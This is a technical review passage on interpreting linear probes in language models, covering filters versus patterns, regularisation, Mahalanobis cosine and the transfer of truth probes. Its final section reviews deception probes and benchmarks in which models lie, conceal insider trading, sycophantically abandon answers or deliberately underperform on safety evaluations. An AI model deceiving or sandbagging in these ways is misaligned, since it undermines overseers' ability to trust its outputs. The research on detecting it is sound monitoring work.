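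The probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas are far from the strong-signal case. If scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.84 means that the class averages are only about 1.4 standard deviations apart, so the two classes' scores overlap heavily. The reassuring result therefore doesn't conflict with theirs, and is more relevant to probes that separate their classes by a wide margin, provided they were also fitted by a method that favours wide margins.

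### Regularisation as a dial

The penalty on large weights also affects how close the weights are to the pattern. For a Fisher probe, adding a constant λ to the diagonal of the within-class covariance gives

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the Fisher direction. When λ is much larger than every variance in Σ, the matrix is almost a multiple of I and w points along δ, which is the pattern of the best probe. The penalty therefore works like a dial between filter and pattern.

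In the Gaussian example, the inverse of Σ + λI is proportional to [0.15 + λ, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02 + λ]. Multiplying it by δ = (3, 0) gives weights proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30), so the suppressor's weight relative to channel 1 is

w₂/w₁ = 0.30/(0.15 + λ)

| λ | w₂/w₁ | Cosine with the difference of means | Examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 1.3% |
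| 0.15 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 5.4% |
| No upper limit | 0 | 1 | 6.9% |

The penalty λ changes the filter most along directions with little noise. Along each principal direction of the noise, the filter divides the signal by the variance plus λ. In the example the two variances are 1.11 and 0.057, so without a penalty the filter amplifies the less noisy direction about 20 times as much as the noisier one. This factor falls to 6 at λ = 0.15 and to 2 at λ = 1. In a language model, where the variances differ much more, the same λ can be far larger than the small variances, and so greatly weaken the filter along those directions, while leaving it almost unchanged along the noisiest ones.

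Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe the same relationship using the condition number κ, the largest variance of Σ + λI divided by the smallest. The difference of means points in the Fisher direction if all variances are equal, and close to it if κ is small. The cosine between the two is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), a lower limit of 0.94 for κ = 2 but only 0.43 for κ = 20.

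A very strong penalty makes the weights match the difference of means only in the coordinate system where the researcher applies the penalty. After standardisation, such a penalty gives each coordinate a weight of δⱼ/σⱼ, where δⱼ is the difference between the class means and σⱼ is the standard deviation. Converting back to the original activations divides by σⱼ again, so the final weight is δⱼ/σⱼ². A pure suppressor gets zero weight, as it should, but a coordinate with low variance still gets far more weight than a high-variance one with the same difference between the classes. Even an extremely strong penalty would therefore not have made the raw weights of Mehrafarin and Konstas equal to their patterns.

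The last row of the table is compatible with Haufe and colleagues' statement that regularisation does not make filters interpretable. Prediction benefits from noise cancelling, so researchers who choose the penalty that predicts best rarely make it as strong as in that row. In the 64-channel simulation, a penalty on squared weights, set by cross-validation, brought the filter closer to the true pattern but left large weights in the corner without a signal. Mehrafarin and Konstas also chose their penalties by predictive performance, measured by AUROC.

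A penalty that favours zero weights behaves similarly. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, applied one to data from the Gaussian example. At the most accurate setting the weights were (0.46, 0.87), close to the original ratio of 1 to 2. Much stronger penalties brought them to (1, 0), but accuracy fell from 98.8% to 92.9%. Kia and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the penalty by a combination of accuracy and similarity to a plausible map of the signal. For brain responses locked to a stimulus, they use the difference between the two mean responses as that map. But a researcher who only wants to locate the signal could use this difference directly.

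### From the filter to the pattern and beyond

The difference of means is not the end of the line. Fel and colleagues place both vectors in a larger family of directions from a statistical method called continuum regression. Let R² again be the squared correlation between the label and the data projected onto a direction v of length 1, and V the variance of the projected data. The method looks for the v that maximises

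R² × V^γ

At γ = 0, only prediction matters, and the result is the Fisher direction. At γ = 1, the result is the difference of means. As γ grows without limit, the labels have less and less effect, and the result approaches the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

Between 0 and 1 this family contains the same directions as the penalty dial. At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to v satisfy

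δ/(vᵀδ) = (1 − γ)Σₓv/V + γv

and solving for v gives a multiple of (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹δ, with λ = γV/(1 − γ). Using the within-class covariance in place of Σₓ only changes the length. In the Gaussian example, λ = 1 corresponds to a γ of about 0.25, so a penalty that misclassifies five times as many examples has covered only a quarter of the distance to the difference of means on this scale.

Fel and colleagues tried a range of values of γ in their experiment with birds whose type always matched the background. The Fisher direction performed worst, below even an ordinary logistic regression probe. As γ increased, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose quickly, stayed level for γ between 1 and 2, and fell as the direction approached the principal component. A nonlinear classifier scored about 1.5 points higher near γ = 1.5 than at γ = 1, while a linear one did not improve.

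Fel and colleagues suggest that the Fisher direction fails because activations vary little along it, so the classifier can still use the background along more variable directions. Sampling error may also have contributed, because they estimated the directions from 512 images in 384 dimensions. The Fisher direction depends heavily on the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate from so few images.

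### Concept vectors in vision models

Researchers who study image classifiers have long used probe weights as "concept activation vectors", directions that stand for a concept such as stripes. They can test whether a classifier relies on the concept by taking the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of the classifier's output, which shows how the output would change if the activation moved a little in that direction. The score is the fraction of images with the concept for which this product is positive, so 0.5 means no consistent effect.

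Pahde and colleagues use a two-channel example to show how the filter can make this test give the wrong result. The classifier has weights (1, −1) and the concept moves activations along (1, 1), so the concept has no effect on the output: 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The pattern gives this result regardless of the noise. The filter's direction shifts to cancel the noise. If it ends up at (1, 0.5), for example, the product is 0.5 and the classifier seems to rely on the concept. With noise in another direction, the product would be negative.

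They then ran the test on three networks trained to recognise artificial birds. Each type of bird had one defining part, such as its wings, and the other parts were random, so the networks had to rely on the defining parts. Scores should therefore have been far from 0.5. They were as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks when the test used patterns, but for only one when it used filters.

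Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to stop networks from relying on irrelevant marks in photographs of skin lesions. They retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the vector and used a separate attribution method to estimate how much of each decision depended on the area of the mark. For an added timestamp, this share in the VGG16 network fell from 62% to 26% when the vector was the pattern, but only to 54–60% when it was one of four kinds of filter.

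The improvement was much smaller in the other two networks. In ResNet18, retraining with the pattern raised accuracy on images with a timestamp from 54% to 73%, but lowered accuracy on images without one from 84% to 76%. With the best filter, accuracy was 83% on images without a timestamp but only 60% on images with one. When the shortcut was brightness in X-rays of hands, three of the four filters gave the same network higher accuracy than the pattern did on images with the shortcut, and the fourth equalled the pattern. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the pattern may have included other useful signals that occur together with the brightness.

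They still recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. For example, some systems score an image on a list of concepts and then classify it from those scores. The final classifier can compensate for filters that point in odd directions, but it needs accurate scores.

### How to compute a pattern

The pattern of a single probe requires only the activations and the probe's scores. For each channel j, the entry is

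aⱼ = Σᵢ (hᵢⱼ − h̄ⱼ)(sᵢ − s̄) / Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

where Σᵢ is a sum over examples, hᵢⱼ is the value of channel j in example i, sᵢ is the score, and a bar marks an average. The scores must come from the probe as its designer trained it. If the probe expects standardised activations, the simplest approach is to standardise them, compute the scores, and then use the original activations for hᵢⱼ. Someone who wants to use the matrix formula Σₓw instead has to divide each weight by the coordinate's standard deviation first. Multiplying the original activations by unconverted weights gives the scores of a different probe.

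Subtracting the averages matters because some channels in a language model have averages far from zero. Suppose a channel stays close to 50 whatever the score, and the average score is 1. Without subtracting the averages, the average product of the channel and the score is about 50, and the channel could dominate the pattern even though it is unrelated to the score.

The share of positive examples also affects the pattern if the probe is imperfect. In the Gaussian example, a probe that uses only channel 1 has the pattern (1, −0.09) when the classes are equal in size. If only 1% of examples are positive, most of the variation in the score is noise, and the pattern becomes (1, −0.27). The false entry for channel 2 triples, though the probe and the signal stay the same. This is a reason to balance the classes when labels are available, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did. The best filter doesn't have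 this problem, because its pattern is (1, 0) in both cases.

The formula above needs only the covariance of each channel with the score, which is 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. The full covariance matrix has almost 17 million entries. Kia and colleagues object that neuroscientists usually have too few samples to estimate that matrix well, but the formula doesn't use it. The formula doesn't require a matrix inverse either, so it works even with fewer examples than channels.

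Sampling error can still be large. With n independent examples per class, the squared cosine between the estimated and the true difference of means is roughly

|δ|² / (|δ|² + 2T/n)

where |δ| is the length of the true difference and T is the sum of the channels' within-class variances. If all 4,096 channels have a variance of 1 and |δ| is 3, the cosine is only about 0.31 with 100 examples per class, 0.72 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 10,000. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective number of examples may be closer to the number of texts.

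It is best to compute a probe's pattern on texts it was not trained on. When there are more channels than training examples, a probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly. Its scores on those examples are then the same as the labels, so its pattern there equals the difference of means, even if the probe is useless on new text.

*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values of patterns, because the signs can depend on the labels, the penalty and correlations between sources. Swapping the labels reverses every sign, which is harmless if the researcher records which class is positive. The penalty can give a suppressor a small entry with a meaningless sign, such as the −0.08 found earlier for λ = 1. For language models, it seems better to keep the signs and ignore entries close to zero, because taking absolute values loses the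 pattern's direction.

A pattern that is good enough to interpret may still predict activations poorly. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* advises against using a transformed decoder to predict brain responses to new stimuli, because its amount of regularisation may not suit that task. For such predictions, it is better to fit a forward model with its own regularisation penalty.

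Finally, the researcher should retrain the probe on different data and compare the patterns. Training on two halves of the data with no texts in common is a stricter test than training on sets that share most of their examples. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove the patterns are correct. Kia and colleagues show that the average cosine between the estimated vectors and the true one is the product of how well the estimates agree with their own average direction, which retraining measures, and how close that average is to the true direction, which it doesn't.

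High agreement between patterns also needs a baseline, because patterns of unrelated probes can have cosines far from zero. Multiplying probe weights by the activation covariance pulls every pattern towards the directions in which activations vary most. Random directions are therefore a poor baseline. Their cosines in p dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√p, or 0.016 for 4,096 channels, so a cosine of 0.1 might look meaningful even when the probes are unrelated. A better baseline comes from training the same kind of probe on shuffled labels and measuring the cosines between the resulting patterns.

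## Truthfulness probes: what the angle between two directions measures

Researchers disagree about whether a language model represents truth in the same way for every subject or differently for each kind of question. Some of the evidence is the angle between the weight vectors of truth probes trained on different datasets. But a weight vector is a filter, and two filters can point in different directions even if the signal has the same pattern in both datasets.

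### Mass-mean probes

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, searched for a common truth direction in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote datasets of simple statements with a fixed form, such as claims that a city is in a certain country, translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of two numbers. Some datasets negated the statements in another by adding "not". They recorded the activation at the full stop of each statement, because swapping activations there between prompts changed whether the model labelled the statement as true.

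In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark distrust logistic regression because it tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel other features. Their mass-mean probe uses the difference of means as its weights. To classify held-out statements from the dataset the probe was trained on, they correct this vector for the within-class covariance, which gives the Fisher direction. For other datasets they omit this correction, so the weights point along the pattern.

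In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. Shared wording doesn't explain this. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier that used only the wording of the statements was right 49% of the time, compared with 97% for the published probes. But a mass-mean probe trained on "larger than" statements failed to transfer to "smaller than" statements, classifying only 7% of them correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the largest one.

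At 7% accuracy, the probe was nearly always wrong rather than guessing. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some other feature correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For example, "Beijing is in China" and its negation both mention a closely associated pair, but only the first is true. Suppose channel 1 represents truth and channel 2 represents close association. True and false statements then differ by (1, 1) in the ordinary dataset and by (1, −1) in the negated one. These two patterns are perpendicular, although truth contributes equally to both. Training on both datasets cancels the association and leaves (1, 0). In practice, adding negated statements about cities to the training data made probes better at classifying negated statements about Spanish words.

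Marks and Tegmark also added each probe's direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model labelled Spanish translations as true or false. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as genuinely true ones, or the reverse. Some of the results were:

| Training statements and model | False to true: logistic regression | False to true: mass-mean | True to false: logistic regression | True to false: mass-mean |
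|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, 13 billion | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations, 13 billion | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Cities, 70 billion | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, 70 billion | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Across all their training sets, the mass-mean direction had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons with logistic regression, although the probes classified these statements about equally well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the logistic regression vectors were also shorter. They scaled each vector so that adding it would raise that probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For a mass-mean probe, this vector is δ. For any other probe, the vector's length is the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between the probe's weights and δ. In the Gaussian example,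 the filter (1, 2) would give a vector of length 1.3, compared with 3 for the difference of means.

A large effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark trained a mass-mean probe on nonfactual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. The probe's direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, perhaps because true translations are much more likely to appear in text than false ones.

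### The case for task-specific truth

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion from a harder test. They had three small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B) answer questions, rather than giving them true and false statements, and used another language model to judge whether each answer was correct. The questions came from seven datasets, four on general knowledge or reading comprehension, one on biology and two on mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the end of the answer and tested it on the other six.

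Probes transferred well between similar datasets, such as two collections of trivia questions, but in most other pairings the transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the test dataset. The cosine between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for the two trivia probes. Across all pairs, the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe transferred, so a linear fit accounted for 35% of the variation. Azizian and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the low cosines and conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that can't be reconciled.

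They support this conclusion with three more results:

- When they used a penalty that sets most weights to zero, probes for different tasks kept mostly different coordinates. The overlap was below 15% for most pairs and above 30% for those that transferred well.
- They tried to build a probe for each task from a weighted sum of the other six probes' weight vectors. It performed worse than a probe trained freely on that task.
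- A probe trained on all seven tasks together performed about as well as the plain sum of the seven separate weight vectors, and slightly worse than each task's own probe. They argue that the sum would have done badly if the directions had overlapped.

A cosine just below 0.5 is far from orthogonal in a 3,584-dimensional space. The more serious problem is that all these comparisons use filters.

### Two filters for one pattern

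Let dataset A be the Gaussian example from earlier, with δ = (3, 0) and the within-class covariance

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

Dataset B has the same δ, but the covariance between its channels is +0.30 instead of −0.30. As with formality and the sports topic in the earlier toy model, only the noise differs. The pattern of the signal is (1, 0) in both datasets. The best filter is (1, 2) for A and (1, −2) for B, because the noise that each has to cancel is reversed. Their cosine is

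(1 × 1 + 2 × (−2)) / (√5 × √5) = −0.6

This is an angle of 127 degrees, so someone who compared only the weights might conclude that truth in A is close to the opposite of truth in B. To see how well A's filter works on B, let s be the difference between the class averages of the score, divided by the score's standard deviation within a class. For bell-shaped scores,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. On dataset B, the within-class variance of A's score is 1.02 + 4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.15 = 2.82. The class averages are still 3 apart, so s = 3/√2.82 = 1.79 and the AUROC is about 0.90:

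| Filter | AUROC on dataset A | AUROC on dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | above 0.999 | 0.90 |
| (1, −2) | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The example also reproduces two of the results that Azizian and colleagues took as support for orthogonality. No multiple of (1, 2) equals (1, −2), so any multiple of A's filter is a worse probe for B than B's own filter. Adding the two filters gives (2, 0), which is also the direction that a probe trained on both datasets would find. On each dataset, it works slightly less well than that dataset's own filter, as in Azizian and colleagues' seven-task experiment, although here the two datasets share one pattern and their filters are not orthogonal. In sparse probes, the penalty can keep different coordinates for two tasks even if many of the same coordinates express the signal in both.

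This shows that a low cosine between filters is compatible with a single truth direction, but it does not prove that noise caused the low cosines in their data.

### The Mahalanobis cosine

The ordinary cosine treats every channel alike, whether the data vary along it or not. The Mahalanobis cosine between two filters u and v weights the comparison by the covariance of the data:

cosΣ(u, v) = uᵀΣₓv / √(uᵀΣₓu × vᵀΣₓv)

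Here Σₓ is the total covariance of the dataset used to compare the probes. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on that dataset, and the terms under the root are the variances of those scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores. It is close to 1 when the probes rank the texts in nearly the same order, with similar spacing, however much their weights differ.

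On dataset B, the total covariance is [3.27, 0.30; 0.30, 0.15]. Multiplying it by B's filter (1, −2) gives (2.67, 0), so the covariance between the scores is 2.67. The variances are 5.07 for A's filter and 2.67 for B's, and

cosΣ = 2.67 / √(5.07 × 2.67) = 0.73

Applying one filter to the other's pattern gives the same number. When both filters are rescaled so that their scores have a variance of 1 on dataset B, A's filter becomes (0.44, 0.89) and the pattern of B's filter becomes (1.63, 0). Their dot product is 0.44 × 1.63 + 0.89 × 0 = 0.73. A's large weight on channel 2 adds nothing to the sum because B's signal doesn't appear in that channel. The weight still lowers the result because it adds noise to A's score, so the rescaling shrinks all of A's weights.

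A change of coordinates doesn't affect the scores, so it doesn't affect their correlation either, but it can change the ordinary cosine. Suppose a researcher divides channel 2 by its within-class standard deviation and converts the weights to match. Each probe still gives every text the same score, and the Mahalanobis cosine remains 0.73, but the ordinary cosine between the two filters changes from −0.6 to 0.25.

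Ordinary cosines can also be low without noise cancelling. Suppose each activation has a third channel with a standard deviation of only 0.01, unrelated to everything else. On dataset A, the filters (1, 2, 10) and (1, 2, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.90, but the third channel contributes so little to their scores that their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.99. Training barely constrains the weights on such a channel, so they may differ arbitrarily between probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that this is common in language models, and estimates that the activations in its main experiments effectively vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions.

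### How closely it follows transfer

The main experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and logistic regression probes. Five datasets contain statements that are true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by ordinary ethical standards. In a sixth, the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In a seventh, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as a lie because it goes against the request. Three existing benchmarks cover insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

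Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes for the five basic kinds of truth also worked well on each other's datasets, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the reversed lies told at the user's request. For each pair of datasets, the researchers compared the transferred probe's AUROC with the cosine between that probe and one trained on the test dataset. A straight line based on the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero when the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, and also when the sycophancy probe had an AUROC of only 0.60 on definitions.

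Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to 24 datasets and three models. They used half of each test dataset to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure the AUROC. The share of variation that a straight line accounts for (R²) was:

| Model and type of dataset | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
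|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.99 | 0.66 |

They also tried a simplified version that uses each coordinate's variance but ignores the covariances. Its R² was 0.44 for truth in the largest model, no better than the ordinary cosine's, and close to zero for the general language tasks. The ordinary cosine therefore does so badly because it ignores how the coordinates vary together, not because their individual scales are unequal.

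### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

Ying and colleagues derive the relationship for two classes of equal size with bell-shaped scores. Let s again be the transferred probe's class separation on the test dataset, and let z be the largest separation that any linear probe can achieve there, which is that of the Fisher direction. The Mahalanobis cosine between the transferred probe and the Fisher probe is

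cosΣ = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

As shown earlier, the total covariance times the Fisher direction points along δ. The covariance between the two scores is therefore proportional to the dot product of the transferred filter with δ, which is the distance between the class averages of that filter's score. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two scores introduces the square root.

When z is very large, the formula approaches s/√(4 + s²). This is an S-shaped function of s, and so is the AUROC, Φ(s/√2). The two curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives an almost straight line with a slope of about 1/√π = 0.56 in the middle:

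AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × cosΣ

For the two mirrored datasets, this gives 0.91 instead of the true 0.90. The relationship can't stay linear near a cosine of 1, because an AUROC can't exceed 1.

The formula has a simpler reading. The correlation between a probe's score and the label is s/√(4 + s²), and for the Fisher probe it is z/√(4 + z²). Dividing one by the other gives exactly the formula above, so

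cosΣ = (transferred probe's correlation with the label) / (Fisher probe's correlation with the label)

In the mirrored example this is 0.67/0.92 = 0.73. In the experiments, z was above 20 for every dataset, which makes the denominator at least 0.995, so the Mahalanobis cosine was almost the same as the correlation between the transferred probe's score and the labels of the test dataset. These z values come from the same examples that determined the reference probe, and with thousands of channels a probe can separate its training examples almost perfectly.

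This makes an R² of 0.98 much less surprising. Correlation with the label and AUROC both measure how well the same probe performs on the same task, so they should agree. A high Mahalanobis cosine is therefore closer to a restatement of good transfer than to a cause of it, although *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* presents the geometry of the probes as an explanation of their transfer. The Mahalanobis cosine is also of little use for predicting transfer to a new dataset before collecting labels because, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, the reference probe needs labelled data from that dataset. Anyone who has those labels could measure the AUROC directly. The more informative finding is how badly the ordinary cosine predicts transfer, since researchers had treated it as evidence about what models represent.

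### Where the relationship breaks down

The formula holds for any transferred probe, including a mass-mean probe, but the reference probe has to be close to the Fisher direction. When Ying and colleagues used differences of means as reference probes, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79. On mirrored dataset B, for example, the difference of means points along (1, 0). Its Mahalanobis cosine is 0.95 with A's filter and 0.90 with B's own filter, even though A's filter has an AUROC of 0.90 on B and B's filter is nearly perfect. B's filter has the lower cosine because it removes noise that stays in the scores of both the mass-mean probe and A's filter.

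The Mahalanobis cosine also depends on the choice of covariance. It becomes s/z when computed with the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance. This is a straight line in s, while the AUROC is still S-shaped, and R² fell to 0.83. For the mirrored datasets, the cosine would be 0.39 instead of 0.73, so two papers that report a "Mahalanobis cosine" may be reporting different quantities.

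Two other problems appeared only in simulations. If even the best probe separates the classes poorly, the slope depends on z, so several such tasks don't fall on one line (R² of 0.67). The slope also becomes steeper when one class is rare, and R² was 0.84 when the share of positive examples ranged from 50% to 0.4%. Positives are normally rare when a probe monitors a deployed model for lies, so a cosine measured on balanced test data can't simply carry over to that setting.

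### What poor transfer says about truth

The objection to comparing weights does not apply to the transfer failures, because Azizian and colleagues measured the low AUROCs directly. A probe trained on trivia and applied to mathematics would have performed poorly whatever the angle between the weights. The researchers also tried to make probes safe for unseen tasks by choosing stricter thresholds, so that a probe would accept at most 30% of wrong answers. The method that met this target comfortably accepted 9% of wrong answers on average, but only 24% of correct ones.

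Poor transfer has at least two possible causes: a change in how the model represents truth, or a change in the noise. The separation s is the gap between class averages divided by a spread. If only the noise changes, the gap stays the same and the spread changes. In the mirrored example, the gap is 3 on both datasets, while the variance within each class rises from 0.42 to 2.82. If channel 2 also varied ten times as much in dataset B, the AUROC of A's filter would fall to 0.60, although truth would still have the pattern (1, 0). If the gap shrinks or reverses, the pattern has changed. Researchers could report the gap and the spread separately to show which failures a correction for the new noise might repair.

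An AUROC well below 0.5 is easier to interpret, because new noise can hide a gap but can't reverse it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, these probes were almost perfect on ordinary statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so they had learned something other than truth. In the middle layers the same kind of probe worked on both, so a comparison at one early layer would have wrongly suggested that the model has no common truth direction.

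An AUROC below 0.5 can also be evidence for a shared direction. The probe trained on lies told at the user's request had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five basic kinds of truth. The statements labelled as lies in its training data were factually true, so a probe that partly detected factual truth would have learned it with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign would give an AUROC of about 0.72.

AUROCs near 0.5 remain ambiguous. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was 0.57 when the list grew to five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. The longer task may use a different representation, or its activations may contain more noise along the first probe's filter. Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model whether a statement is correct made the weights of some factual probes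 nearly perpendicular to those of probes trained without the question. That comparison uses ordinary cosines, so by itself it doesn't show that the pattern changed.

### Joint training and patterns

Training a probe on several datasets can reveal a direction that single-dataset probes miss. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, one probe trained on all the datasets performed about as well on each as the best individual probe, including on the sycophantic lies. The researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones. Azizian and colleagues got a similar result by training on all seven tasks, but they interpreted the resulting direction as a sum of unrelated directions.

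Joint training can't show which of these interpretations is correct. Suppose truth moves activations by (3, 0) in one dataset and by (0, 3) in another, with independent noise of variance 1 in each channel. The two datasets share no truth direction, and a probe trained on either is at chance on the other. Yet the filter (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.93 on each dataset, close to the 0.98 for a probe trained on that dataset alone. The researchers who proposed the spectrum hypothesis suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones.

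A stricter test leaves the target dataset out of training. When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, performance dropped substantially on every task. More varied training data may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also cites gains from diverse training data. It also cites evidence that paraphrases and typos can disrupt truth probes.

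Researchers can also avoid filters and compare differences of means. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct answers, separately for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Across five models, no two of these directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero. Noise cancelling can't explain these low cosines, because a difference of means doesn't cancel noise.

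Sampling error can explain part of the large angles between directions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, choosing the answer with the highest score along the science direction raised accuracy on the biology questions by 20 percentage points over choosing the answer that the model considered most probable. The biology direction gave no improvement on them. If the true directions were perpendicular, the science direction would not separate the average correct biology answer from the average wrong one. The biology direction was probably a poor estimate, since it came from only 10 to 30 questions. The TruthfulQA result is harder to attribute to sampling error. The science direction improved accuracy there by 5 points and TruthfulQA's own direction by 42, so the direction that separates correct answers from popular misconceptions seems to differ from the one that separates them from ordinary wrong answers.

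Erasure experiments also give evidence about patterns. The spectrum researchers removed all linearly readable information about one kind of truth from the activations, then trained new probes on the other kinds. These probes still separated true from false statements almost perfectly on their own datasets, but were at chance on the erased one. If every kind of truth had exactly the same pattern, removing it once would have removed it everywhere. So the activations contain information specific to each dataset, but that information may not be about truth. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions. If it had some habit in one dataset that distinguished the two, such as a usual way of making a claim false, that habit would survive the erasure of another dataset's pattern and look like a separate kind of truth.

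## Deception probes: changed noise and labels that carry something else

Researchers can train truth probes on true and false statements from reference works, but for deception they need examples of a model deceiving someone. The simplest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. A probe trained on such examples may detect the lie, the instruction to lie, or anything else that accompanies them. It also has to work on text that looks very different from its training data.

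### A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe its training method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The training data are short factual statements, each written into a conversation as if it were the model's reply. Every statement appears twice, once after a system prompt (the operator's instructions) that asks the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once after a prompt that asks it to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to tell from a token's activation which prompt the model received. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so they might include "The blue whale is the" but not "largest" or "smallest". The probe therefore can't learn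 to detect whether the statement is true.

They score a new reply by averaging the probe's scores over the reply's tokens. They set the cut-off so that the probe flags 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests.

The original tests covered cases in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, or plays a character with a reason to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 on these tests, which is surprisingly good for a probe trained on simple facts.

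The results at a fixed cut-off were less secure. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code did not match the method. The code set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all Alpaca replies, instead of averaging the scores within each reply first. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught in the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73%. The correction must therefore have raised the cut-off, although averages usually vary less than single-token scores. The cut-off may have risen because short replies can have extreme averages but contribute few tokens to the pool.

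Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe also raises false alarms, flagging many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

### Tests on other kinds of lie

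Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and tested it on ten datasets. Several come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. They also trained probes with 16 more specific pairs of prompts, about bluffing, concealment, lying under pressure and so on. For each dataset they report the best of these:

| Dataset | AUROC with the original prompts | AUROC with the best specific prompts |
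|---|---|---|
| Persuasion game with instructions to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

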